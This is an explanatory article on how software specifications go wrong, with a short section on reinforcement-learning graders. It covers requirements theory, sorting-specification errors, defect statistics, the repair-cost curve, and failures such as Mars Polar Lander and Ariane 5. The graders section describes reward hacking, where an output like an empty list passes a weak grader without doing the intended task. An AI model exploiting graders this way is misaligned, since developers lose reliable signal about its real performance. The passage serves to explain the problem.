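# Why correct specifications are hard to write: the software engineering evidence and what it predicts for AI training

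## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

In software engineering, a specification is a statement of what a system must do, written as prose, a formula in logic or a set of tests. Programmers write code to meet it, and testers and proof tools check the code against it. A program that departs from its specification has a bug, but a program can also meet its specification exactly and still do something nobody wanted, because the specification left out a condition or its author was wrong about the environment where the program would run. Software engineers have studied such errors in specifications since the 1970s. The errors now matter in artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems using automatic checks that score the systems' output, and those checks are specifications.

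### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" interchangeably. The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave distinguished the two terms in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave recalls that when they began working on formal methods for requirements, they could not write meaningful specifications until they had settled more basic questions, such as what it means for a machine to control an event.

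In their scheme a *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use. It usually concerns things outside the computer, such as passengers or theatre seats. A *specification* covers only the machine's behaviour at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals it can sense and the actions it can take. A *domain assumption* is a claim about the surroundings that must hold whatever the machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

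E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with each other. Without that condition the relation would be worthless, since anything at all follows from a contradiction.

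*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applies the scheme to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it doesn't want the machine to keep out anyone who has paid. As a formula, the first rule is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The controlling computer cannot enforce this directly, because it has no sensor for a person entering and cannot make anyone insert a coin. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier.

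Facts about the mechanism have to close the gap. Every entry follows a push, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through, so entries never outnumber pushes. Keeping pushes from outnumbering coins is therefore enough. Nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. Jackson and Zave derive from these facts a specification that mentions only signals the computer can sense or send. When the barrier is open and the pushes have used up the coins, the machine must lock it within 760 milliseconds. When the barrier is locked and an unused coin remains, the machine must unlock it within 250 milliseconds. The lock and unlock signals must also alternate, because nobody knows what the mechanism does if they don't.

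If the zoo had asked for payments and entries to alternate, so that a coin counts only after the previous visitor has gone in, the requirement would be wrong. A teacher who paid for a whole class before sending the children through would be stuck at the gate, even if every later step were flawless. If the requirement is right but an engineer writes 900 milliseconds in the specification where the derivation gives 760, a second visitor can slip in on one coin while the program follows the specification exactly. If the requirement and the specification are both right but the damping wears out, so that pushes come half a second apart, visitors get in free even though nobody has changed the software and it still passes all its tests.

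A specification can depend on a false assumption that seems unrelated to the system. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose computer releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioner can also speed up the engine.

### The outputs a specification admits

For a single piece of code the picture narrows to an input x and an output y. The *precondition* P(x) is what must be true of the input before the code runs. The *postcondition* Q(x, y) is what must be true of the output afterwards, given that input. If the input violates P, the code may do anything. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define from these the set of outputs that a specification admits for an input:

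A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

A program meets the specification if, for every x that satisfies P, its output lies in A(x).

If A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input, the specification fixes the program's results completely. If A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input, the specification is *underdetermined*. (Silva and colleagues call this "weak", which is easy to confuse with "too weak", a term with a different meaning.) If A(x) is empty for some permitted input, the specification is *unsatisfiable*, and no program can meet it. If no input satisfies P, the specification is *vacuous*, and every program meets it because there is no permitted input on which a program could fail. The shortest vacuous specification is the precondition "requires false". *SpecRL* (2026) also calls "ensures true" vacuous, a postcondition that every output meets.

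Unsatisfiable specifications seldom look absurd. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) describes two goals for the emergency cooling of a nuclear plant. The safety injection signal should be on exactly when the water pressure is below a set point, and it should be off during normal start-up and cool-down. Each goal is sensible, and a controller can usually satisfy both, but not when the pressure is below the set point during start-up. The paper resolves the conflict by weakening the pressure rule to make an exception for start-up and cool-down.

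The definitions so far concern the specification alone, but whether it is *wrong* depends on what its author wanted. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues call a specification too weak if it allows even one program with undesired behaviour, and too strong if it rules out some behaviour the author wants. The same specification can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

An underdetermined specification may be perfectly good. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two Smiths can come in either order, and which comes first may not matter to anyone. The turnstile specification is underdetermined on purpose. It lets the machine lock the barrier at any moment within the 760 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits, because another coin may drop in the meantime and make locking unnecessary, so a specification that fixed the moment would give a worse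 turnstile.

When a task has only one right answer, though, a specification that allows two outputs for the same input is too weak. Silva and colleagues show a program that computes the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given limit. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a limit of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the specification. Even a specification that allows only one output can be wrong, because that output may be the wrong one.

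### The sorting example

Goldweber and colleagues use a sorting routine to show how easily a plausible specification goes wrong. The routine has no precondition. It takes a list of whole numbers and should return the same numbers in ascending order. Newcomers often write only one postcondition, that each number in the output is less than or equal to the next.

For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the intended output [1, 2, 6, 7] meets the condition, but so do [1, 42, 100] and the empty list. The empty list passes because the condition only restricts neighbouring numbers, and an empty list has none. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification for every input, and a proof tool will correctly certify it. This is possible because the postcondition constrains the output without relating it to the input.

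We can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. (A collection in which counts matter but order does not is called a *multiset*.) If the condition ignored the counts, [3, 5] would be an acceptable output for [3, 3, 5]. With both conditions in place, A(x) for the input [1, 6, 7, 2] contains one list instead of infinitely many.

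Expressing the same idea, that nothing gets lost, as "output equals input" makes the specification too strong. Lists have an order, so the output would have to be 1, 6, 7, 2 and also be ascending. A(x) is now empty for every list that is not already sorted, so no correct sorting program can pass. This error is easier to notice than the too-weak one, where everything passed, because the proof fails and the developer looks for the cause. They will probably check the program first, since people tend to trust the specification.

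Another way to make the failing proof go through, though a bad one, is to add the precondition that the input is already in ascending order. The specification becomes satisfiable again, but it no longer covers any list that needs sorting, so a program that returns its input unchanged meets it.

### Tests and graders as specifications

A test suite is also a partial specification, written as examples. Each test gives an input and the output that the program should return. Examples can settle things that prose leaves open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A test with this input would specify which output is correct, at least for this list.

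The suite limits A(x) to one output for each input it tests and allows any output for every other input. A program can therefore pass by looking up the expected answers in a table, without sorting or removing anything. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Proof* that a finite set of inputs cannot certify behaviour on other inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. But a formula is not always the better specification. A single ordinary test, with [1, 6, 7, 2] as its input, would have caught the empty-list program that the ascending-order formula allowed. Tests can also be too strong. A test that expects the two Smiths in a particular order will fail a correct program that returns them in the other order.

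The same analysis applies to reinforcement learning, a method that developers use to train AI models. A model attempts a task many times, a *grader* gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks each answer. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes it. Many open-ended tasks have no such program. The common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

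The reward reflects what the developers meant only as far as the grader does. In training, the grader is the specification, and A(x) is the set of outputs it accepts for task x. If the grader gives partial marks, it ranks outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them, and training pushes the model towards the top of that ranking.

If a developer trains a model to sort lists and the grader checks only for ascending order, returning an empty list earns full marks. An *exploit* is an output like this, which passes the grader but doesn't do what the developer intended. Exploits can occur even when the grader works as designed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to write verified programs. The reward was correct relative to the specification, but the specification was too weak to define the behaviour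 the researchers wanted.

### Why no proof can reach the author's intent

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. A proof can only connect one formal statement to another, so it can't show that the specification matches what its author intended. Engineers can prove that E and S together entail R once they have written all three in logic, but the author's intent is not a formal statement. Writing it down as one produces a second specification, and engineers would still have to ask whether that one matches the intent. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that matching a specification to its author's intent will always be a matter of best effort. Lahiri considers the user the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

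*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) distinguishes verification from validation. *Verification* compares a program with its specification, and the specification with the written requirements and assumptions. If the texts are precise enough, these comparisons can be objective, and a machine might do them. *Validation* compares the written requirements and assumptions with the world, and two competent people can disagree about the result. Easterbrook's example is a door that unlocks when someone types a valid password. The requirement is that only authorised people get in, and the assumption is that they remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That assumption may be true enough in an office, but it is false in a care home where the residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them. Any proof about the door software would be the same in both buildings.

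Sometimes people don't yet have a definite intent for the specification to match. Jackson points out that everyday terms are imprecise. An airline system needs to keep track of flights, but it may not be clear whether a cancelled flight counts as one. A formal specification has to settle this, even though the airline's staff may never have needed to.

A proof can make matters worse by giving people confidence in the wrong statement. Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) note in *claimcheck* that a proof of something narrower than the author asked for is worthless but passes every check. Showing that a specification is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, because it takes only one output that the specification allows and the author immediately rejects, such as the empty list in the sorting example. Tools can search for such outputs, and for contradictions and conditions that never apply,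 but a person still has to review the results and decide whether they were intended.

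## How many software defects begin in requirements, and what they cost

Few software projects record where their defects came from, but some have kept records good enough to estimate how many began in the requirements. In studies based on these records, "requirements" means the documents describing what to build, so a requirements defect can be a mistake in what Jackson and Zave call a requirement, a specification or a domain assumption.

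### Shares of defects by origin

In *Software Requirements*, Bell and Thayer (1976) of the American defence contractor TRW made an early attempt to count requirements problems. They studied the 2,500-page specification of a ballistic missile defence system with about a million machine instructions. Two formal reviews, in 1973 and 1975, found 972 separate problems. Incorrect requirements were the most common kind in both reviews.

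The software engineer Barry Boehm split a graduate class at UCLA into two teams for a small software project. One team turned a one-paragraph memo about a student job-matching service into a 48-page requirements document, and the other designed the system from that document. Senior TRW staff thought the document was better than most. The design team still reported 32 problems with it in writing, and Boehm, who sat in on the meetings, estimated the true number at more than 50, or over one per page.

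Problems per page don't measure what share of all defects began in requirements, so Bell and Thayer cite a companion study of errors in finished code. In large, complex systems, up to 12% of these errors came from requirements and went unnoticed until testing.

Requirements accounted for a smaller share of problems at AT&T. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed developers about the change requests they had handled while testing one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. Developers returned about 68% of the questionnaires. Requirements problems accounted for 4.9% of the requests, design problems for 10.6% and coding problems for 18.2%. Most of the other requests were duplicates, misunderstandings by users or faults in the tests and the test environment.

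Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012), in *Exploring the missing link*, found that requirements faults caused a much larger share of failures in a safety-critical NASA mission. They analysed 1,257 change requests from almost ten years of development and operation, each filed because the software had failed, or could have failed, to meet a requirement. Project analysts had assigned each request a single root cause from a fixed list. The paper's percentages imply that requirements faults and coding faults each caused about a third of the failures, integration faults a little over a fifth, and design faults about 6%.

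Requirements faults were less common among the mission's most serious failures. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* examined about 2,500 requests from the same mission and found that coding faults caused 53% of the failures in orbit and almost half of the safety-critical ones. Only 3% of the requests came from orbit, and fewer than 9% were safety-critical. Requirements faults were probably less common in these groups partly because engineers caught many of them before anyone had written the code. In the 1,257-request sample, 59% of the failures with a requirements cause needed changes only to requirements documents. Three earlier studies of other systems also found that coding, interface and integration faults together were about as common as, or more common than, requirements and design faults, although Robyn Lutz's study of spacecraft software traced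 many safety-related errors to requirements.

### Kinds of requirements defect

In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski (2016) classified 588 requirements defects from a Bosch project that developed a voltage converter for mild hybrid cars. A team of about 50 people had reported the defects over four and a half years, in a set of system requirements that numbered around 2,000 by the end. The researchers did not count defects with other origins, so their data can't show what share of all defects begin in requirements.

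About 35% of the defects were incorrect requirements and 26% were incomplete ones. Another 13% made the requirements hard to modify, 8% were ambiguities and 5% were inconsistencies. Many were small slips. A requirement for a cooling fan omitted that it applied only to converter versions that had one. In seven cases, engineers entered a plausible provisional value to run a test and forgot to replace it when they had data on the real hardware. One requirement limited a voltage to the permitted overshoot, when the limit should have been the target voltage plus the overshoot. Another type of defect was using the word "average" without specifying which samples to average, so two developers could read it differently and neither result would look obviously wrong.

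The mix of requirements defects varies between projects. Langenfeld and colleagues compare their figure for incompleteness with an earlier study by Lauesen and Vinter, who found that about 60% of the requirements defects in a much smaller project came from unstated demands.

### Deciding where a defect began

All these percentages depend on someone's judgement about where each defect began. Engineers can't check a requirements document by running it, as they can with code, and there may be no other record of what people wanted. Often nobody notices a gap until the system misbehaves, and then someone has to decide in hindsight what the document should have said.

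Suppose an invoicing program crashes when it processes a customer who has never ordered anything, and the requirements don't mention such customers. An analyst could call this a missing requirement, because the document should have covered the case. The analyst could also call it a design omission, or a coding error, since a competent programmer would have prevented the crash anyway. All three classifications are reasonable, and the same line of code may fix the defect whichever one the analyst chooses.

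Bell and Thayer thought that engineers often fail to recognise requirements problems, or blame them on bad design or the limits of the computer. In four large projects, the most common type of error found in testing was missing logic, which made up between 8% and 18% of the problems reported. More complete requirements might have prevented some of these errors, but working out how many afterwards was practically impossible. Bell and Thayer's figure of 12% could therefore be too low.

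The share of defects attributed to requirements in the AT&T data depends heavily on the counting rule. It is 4.9% of all change requests, including duplicates and misunderstandings, but 15% if we count only requirements, design and coding problems. Perry and Stieg also asked developers for the underlying causes of the design and coding faults, and the developers attributed 7.4% of them to missing or ambiguous requirements. Counting those as requirements defects raises the share to about 21%. The developers attributed another 17.8% to "lack of knowledge", meaning that they hadn't realised they needed to know something. Treating all of these as unstated requirements would raise the share to 36%, though that would be too generous. The developers' answers are also uncertain, because they gave them from memory one to nine months after the repair.

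The NASA analysts recorded a requirements fault whenever a coding error resulted from a missing requirement, which may explain part of the gap between their one third and AT&T's 4.9%. Their figure would have been even higher if they had counted every request that led to a change in a requirements document. About 61% of requests did, nearly twice the share that had a requirements fault as the root cause. The 61% includes many integration faults, which engineers repaired by editing lists of commands that this mission kept in its requirements documents, and some coding faults, which they repaired by rewriting the requirement to match the code.

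The number of requirements defects recorded also depends on when counting starts. AT&T tracked problems only from the testing phase onwards, and its staff dealt with earlier ones informally. At Bosch, reviewers caught 509 of the 588 requirements defects in requirements reviews. If Bosch had kept records the way AT&T did, more than 85% of these defects would have gone unrecorded.

People disagree about what is wrong with a requirements document even when they have it in front of them. The two people who classified the Bosch defects agreed on 75% of a sample of 16. In the UCLA class, the students classified none of the problems they reported as inconsistencies, but Bell and Thayer found three inconsistencies in the same reports.

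The projects with usable data are probably not typical either. Bell and Thayer point out that only disciplined projects keep such records, and that these projects tend to write better requirements. Ordinary projects may have more requirements defects than any of these studies found.

In the lecture slides *Writing code during requirements determination*, Berry (2022) attributes a much higher share, 50–85% of all defects in deployed software, to missing, wrong or unnecessary requirements. The highest share that any of these studies found by assigning root causes was one third, for the NASA mission. The NASA share exceeds 50% only if it includes every defect whose repair involved changing a requirements document.

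### The cost-escalation curve

A better-known claim is that an error in the requirements is many times more expensive to fix late in a project than early. The figure usually given is about 100 times. The argument for this is sensible. Developers may write hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation based on one sentence in a requirements document. If that sentence is wrong, they have to change all of it.

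*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the sources of the claim that errors cost more to fix the later developers find them. Boehm first reported this effect in 1976 and published the famous chart of it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart plots the relative cost of fixing an error against the phase in which developers found it, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rises about a hundredfold before delivery for large projects, and less steeply for small ones.

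Other researchers cannot check the curve, because the companies' individual data points were never published. It is also unclear what "cost" means, because some of the underlying studies measured calendar time, some working time and some price.

When Menzies and colleagues traced later citations of the effect, nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 NASA report appeared to have broader support, with a table of nine entries from studies of error costs. Only Boehm's entry used real data from multiple projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one had no stated basis.

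Berry reproduces those nine entries in the 2022 slides and averages them to get a 177-fold increase in cost for requirements errors found in testing. Most of that comes from one entry of 1,000, the one with no stated basis. Without it, the average is 74. The slides also list NASA's own estimates, which range from 21 to 186 depending on which of three methods the agency used.

Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, writes that he taught the curve for over twenty years before reading the new evidence. He quickly checked four undergraduate textbooks and found the curve in all of them.

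Some evidence for the curve comes from sources other than Boehm. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they didn't provide the raw data. Other reports found a much smaller increase. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some classes of non-critical defect took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

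### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014. The developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers estimated the repair time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review session or test, including repairs, by the number of defects removed. The table gives the results for defects that arose in the requirements phase.

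| Where developers removed the defect | Median time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among defects from all phases, the one exception was defects from initial planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Menzies and colleagues conclude that delay has no consistent effect on how long a repair takes.

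In the table, though, requirements defects that survived until integration or system testing took roughly two to three times as long to fix as those caught in the first review. Repair times varied so much that a real increase of this size could easily fail a significance test. The data are consistent with a threefold increase but hard to reconcile with a hundredfold one.

One reply is that these projects differed greatly from those Boehm described. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code, so a wrong requirement had little time to spread into other work. Boehm's own curve was flatter for small projects than for large ones. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers check their own work against a checklist and colleagues then inspect it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Teams that choose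 such a method may be unusually careful, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that developed it.

The data also stop at delivery, while the largest multipliers are usually for errors found later. Menzies and colleagues respond that Boehm's curve climbs steeply well before delivery, so they should have seen at least some of the increase. This is a good argument against the curve as Boehm drew it, but the data don't show what an error costs once customers depend on the software, when much of the expense may never appear in a developer's time log.

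Other data do show an increase, but usually a modest one. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones plotted 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. The curve's exact shape is uncertain because the analysis treats all neighbouring phases as equally far apart.

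The increase at Bosch was steeper, at nearly sevenfold. Requirements defects took an average of 3.4 hours to fix when engineers found them during further work on the requirements, 5.4 hours at design review, 19.9 hours in system testing and 22.7 hours in vehicle testing. These averages come from only 76 defects, in a project that involved hardware as well as software. Berry also lists a 2017 study by Hamill with an average increase of 24 times.

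Even where late repairs cost more, the delay may not be the cause. Defects that survive until vehicle testing have already got past several reviews, so they are likely to be more difficult. The most expensive repair at Bosch took 86 hours and fixed a contradiction involving 16 requirements, spread over several documents, about how error signals interact. This might have been slow to resolve at any stage. Dividing the average cost of late repairs by the average cost of early ones compares different defects, whereas the popular claim is about the same defect found at different times.

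Looking for defects early also costs money, as Jones points out, and the usual argument for early detection leaves this out. Some people won't read a requirements document but will try out a running program, so for some errors a later check may be cheaper.

Requirements defects are still common, and some take a very long time to fix. At AT&T, faults caused by ambiguous or missing requirements took longer to fix than faults with any other cause listed on the questionnaire. At Bosch, omissions that got past the requirements reviews took an average of 17 hours to fix, and contradictions took 29. But all the late repairs at Bosch together took roughly 1,100 hours, less than a year's work for one team member. There is much weaker support for the popular multipliers, which describe how much repair effort grows when defects are found late. If effort at Bosch had grown a hundredfold, the average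 repair during vehicle testing would have taken 340 hours instead of 23.

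## Spacecraft and other safety-critical failures traced to requirements

Repair time is a poor measure of a defect that destroys the system before anyone can repair it. In several accidents, software behaved as its designers intended, or as its written requirements allowed, and still wrecked a spacecraft or an aircraft. Official investigators examined the code and test records, so we know in unusual detail how a necessary condition was left out.

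### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its antenna turned away from Earth as planned before the lander entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so investigators had to work out the cause from the design and ground tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had probably shut down the descent engines too early.

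The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of the first contact, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. Some of the engineers knew from tests that the jolt of unfolding usually produced a brief false touchdown signal.

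The requirements for the spacecraft as a whole contained three rules about the sensors:

- The software must read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere, but must not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40).
- It must test each sensor before using it and disregard any that has failed.
- It must treat two consecutive touchdown readings from one sensor as a landing.

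None of these rules mentioned the false signal. The ban on using early readings would have protected against it, but a programmer who didn't know about the signal couldn't tell why the ban mattered.

When engineers turned these rules into flight software requirements, they left out only the ban. The requirements called for a landing event after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor, but did not specify that both readings had to come from below 40 metres.

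The program stored a flag for each leg. Two consecutive touchdown readings set the flag to true, and nothing reset it to false. JPL reconstructed what would have happened if a leg's sensor had given a false signal long enough to set the flag.

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored flag | Shutdown enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | No |
| Legs unfold at 1,500 m | Contact, twice in a row | True | No |
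| Rest of the descent to 40 m | No contact | True | No |
| 40 m | No contact | True | Yes, so the engines stop |

The program also tested the sensors at 40 metres, but it only checked whether they were wrongly on at that moment. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. John Casani, who chaired the board, said in his *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped and would have hit the ground at about 22, roughly nine times the intended speed.

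All this depends on how long the false signal lasted. A signal from a single leg was enough to shut down the engines if it covered two consecutive readings. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two, and a signal shorter than 10 never did. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of another lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The six signals lasted between 7 and 27 milliseconds. In the first test, the signal from one leg would have shut down the engines, and in the second, the signal from either of two legs would have.

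In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement was that the engines keep running until the lander was on the ground. The software specification met this requirement only under the domain assumption that two consecutive touchdown readings meant a leg had landed. That assumption was false for a few hundredths of a second, more than a minute before landing. The specification was also too weak, because it allowed both the program that flew and a correct one. The 2001 project corrected the program by adding one line that reset the flag to false before each check.

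Casani told Congress that the function for ignoring early signals "was not properly implemented", which suggests a coding error. The program did violate the requirements for the whole spacecraft, since it used a reading taken at 1,500 metres. It's much harder to find a violation of the software requirements, which the programmers had to implement and the testers had to check.

Several tests came close to exposing the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. Two weeks later, the programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs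 again. They also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which made them more confident in the design.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing to them, and they were satisfied. An engineer discovered the fault by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the button too early when simulating touchdown, released it, and was surprised when the software shut down the engines anyway.

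The board had little doubt that this destroyed Mars Polar Lander, but it had no flight data to confirm it. Casani listed six other plausible causes, including loss of control and a landing site that no lander could have survived.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, ran almost the same software as on Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this let launch crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. The function had no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

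The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never flew fast enough horizontally to exceed that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly, and the conversion failed.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the system's specification.

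The failed conversion alone need not have destroyed the rocket. But the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error so that an identical backup could take over, which made sense for a random hardware fault. The backup, however, was running the same software on the same flight and had failed 72 milliseconds earlier. (Even an independently written backup might have shared the mistaken assumption about velocity.) The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the flight computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay.

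Two domain assumptions were false: that Ariane 5's horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range, and that an error in one inertial reference unit meant the other was healthy. The supplier had followed the shutdown specification exactly.

The board attributed the failure to "specification and design errors in the software", a conclusion that ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) repeated. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued instead that the software engineers were not to blame, because the faults lay in how the project had captured its requirements and assumptions and then designed and sized the whole computing system. Much of this dispute is about whose job it was to write down the expected range of velocities, and neither side claims that anyone did so.

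### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, on 23 September 1999, when it flew too low and entered the Martian atmosphere. Lockheed Martin had supplied thruster data in imperial units, and JPL's navigators used the numbers as if they were metric. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated how much each firing changed the orbiter's path.

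The navigators' assumption that the file was in metric units was false, but it isn't clear that the specification was wrong. In *Testimony of Thomas Young*, the chairman of an independent review of NASA's Mars programme told Congress that the specified units were metric. On that account, the program failed to meet a correct specification. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson reports two other accounts. The writer James Oberg claimed that JPL had never specified the units, while the developers blamed a change they made to reused software.

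The developers' account is the most detailed, and it agrees with Young's about the specification. They had taken over a program from an earlier Mars orbiter and an interface specification that required metric units. The old program included the factor of 4.45 inside an equation, with no comment that made it obvious. The new orbiter had different thrusters, so the developers replaced the equation and unknowingly removed the conversion. Formal acceptance testing didn't reveal the mistake because someone had worked out the expected answers by hand and left out the same factor.

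If this version is right, Mars Climate Orbiter is a weaker example of a requirements failure than Mars Polar Lander, because the documents specified the units and a test based on that requirement would have caught the error.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. That response would have been appropriate only if the sensor reading had matched the aircraft's actual angle to the oncoming air.

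Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, includes the crashes in a catalogue of software incidents, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. The paper classifies them as an unanticipated response to faulty sensor input, and as something the developers could not reasonably have known about in advance.

The second judgement is hard to accept. It may have been difficult to predict exactly how a sensor fault would combine with other events on the 737 MAX, but sensors are known to fail. The requirements for Mars Polar Lander included a test for failed sensors two decades earlier. Prokop's own catalogue includes a Qantas Airbus A330 whose autopilot pitched the nose down in 2008 after spikes in its sensor data, seriously injuring 12 people.

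### Errors found in testing Voyager and Galileo

Most errors never cause an accident, so accidents are a poor guide to which errors are common. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (54%) counted as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects, with 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

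Lutz traced the errors from the faults in the program to the human mistakes behind them, and then to the weaknesses in the development process that had let those mistakes through. The safety-related errors tended to have different causes from the others. They came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

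Lutz's results seem to conflict with Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's finding that coding faults caused almost half of the safety-critical failures in a later NASA mission. One possible reason is that the errors Lutz studied were all found in late testing. By then, programmers had usually tested each piece of code against its written requirements, which removes many coding errors but can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Requirements errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors that remain. The studies also used different rules for assigning causes, and Lutz studied only two spacecraft.

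Unlike a collection of accidents, Lutz's sample includes errors that were not safety-related, so it allows a comparison between the dangerous errors and the rest.

### Prokop's 55 incidents

Prokop's catalogue contains 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every credibly documented case they could find in which software behaved unexpectedly and different code might have changed the outcome. About 90% of the incidents involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles. The rest were well-known failures of medical devices and commercial systems.

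The teams then answered the same questions about each incident and judged that added code could have prevented 22 of them (40%). They considered nine (16%) impossible to foresee with reasonable effort. Only ten (18%, though the paper's abstract says 16%) were traditional programming errors, such as typing mistakes or badly coordinated parallel processes. None came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system.

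The software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents and stopped responding in the other eight. Leveson also found that software involved in accidents had usually done the wrong thing, often by following its specification exactly, whereas engineers had prepared mainly for parts to stop working.

All nine unforeseeable incidents are among the 22 that involved missing code. So even by Prokop's figures, the teams thought that in 13 of those 22, the project could reasonably have known what was missing.

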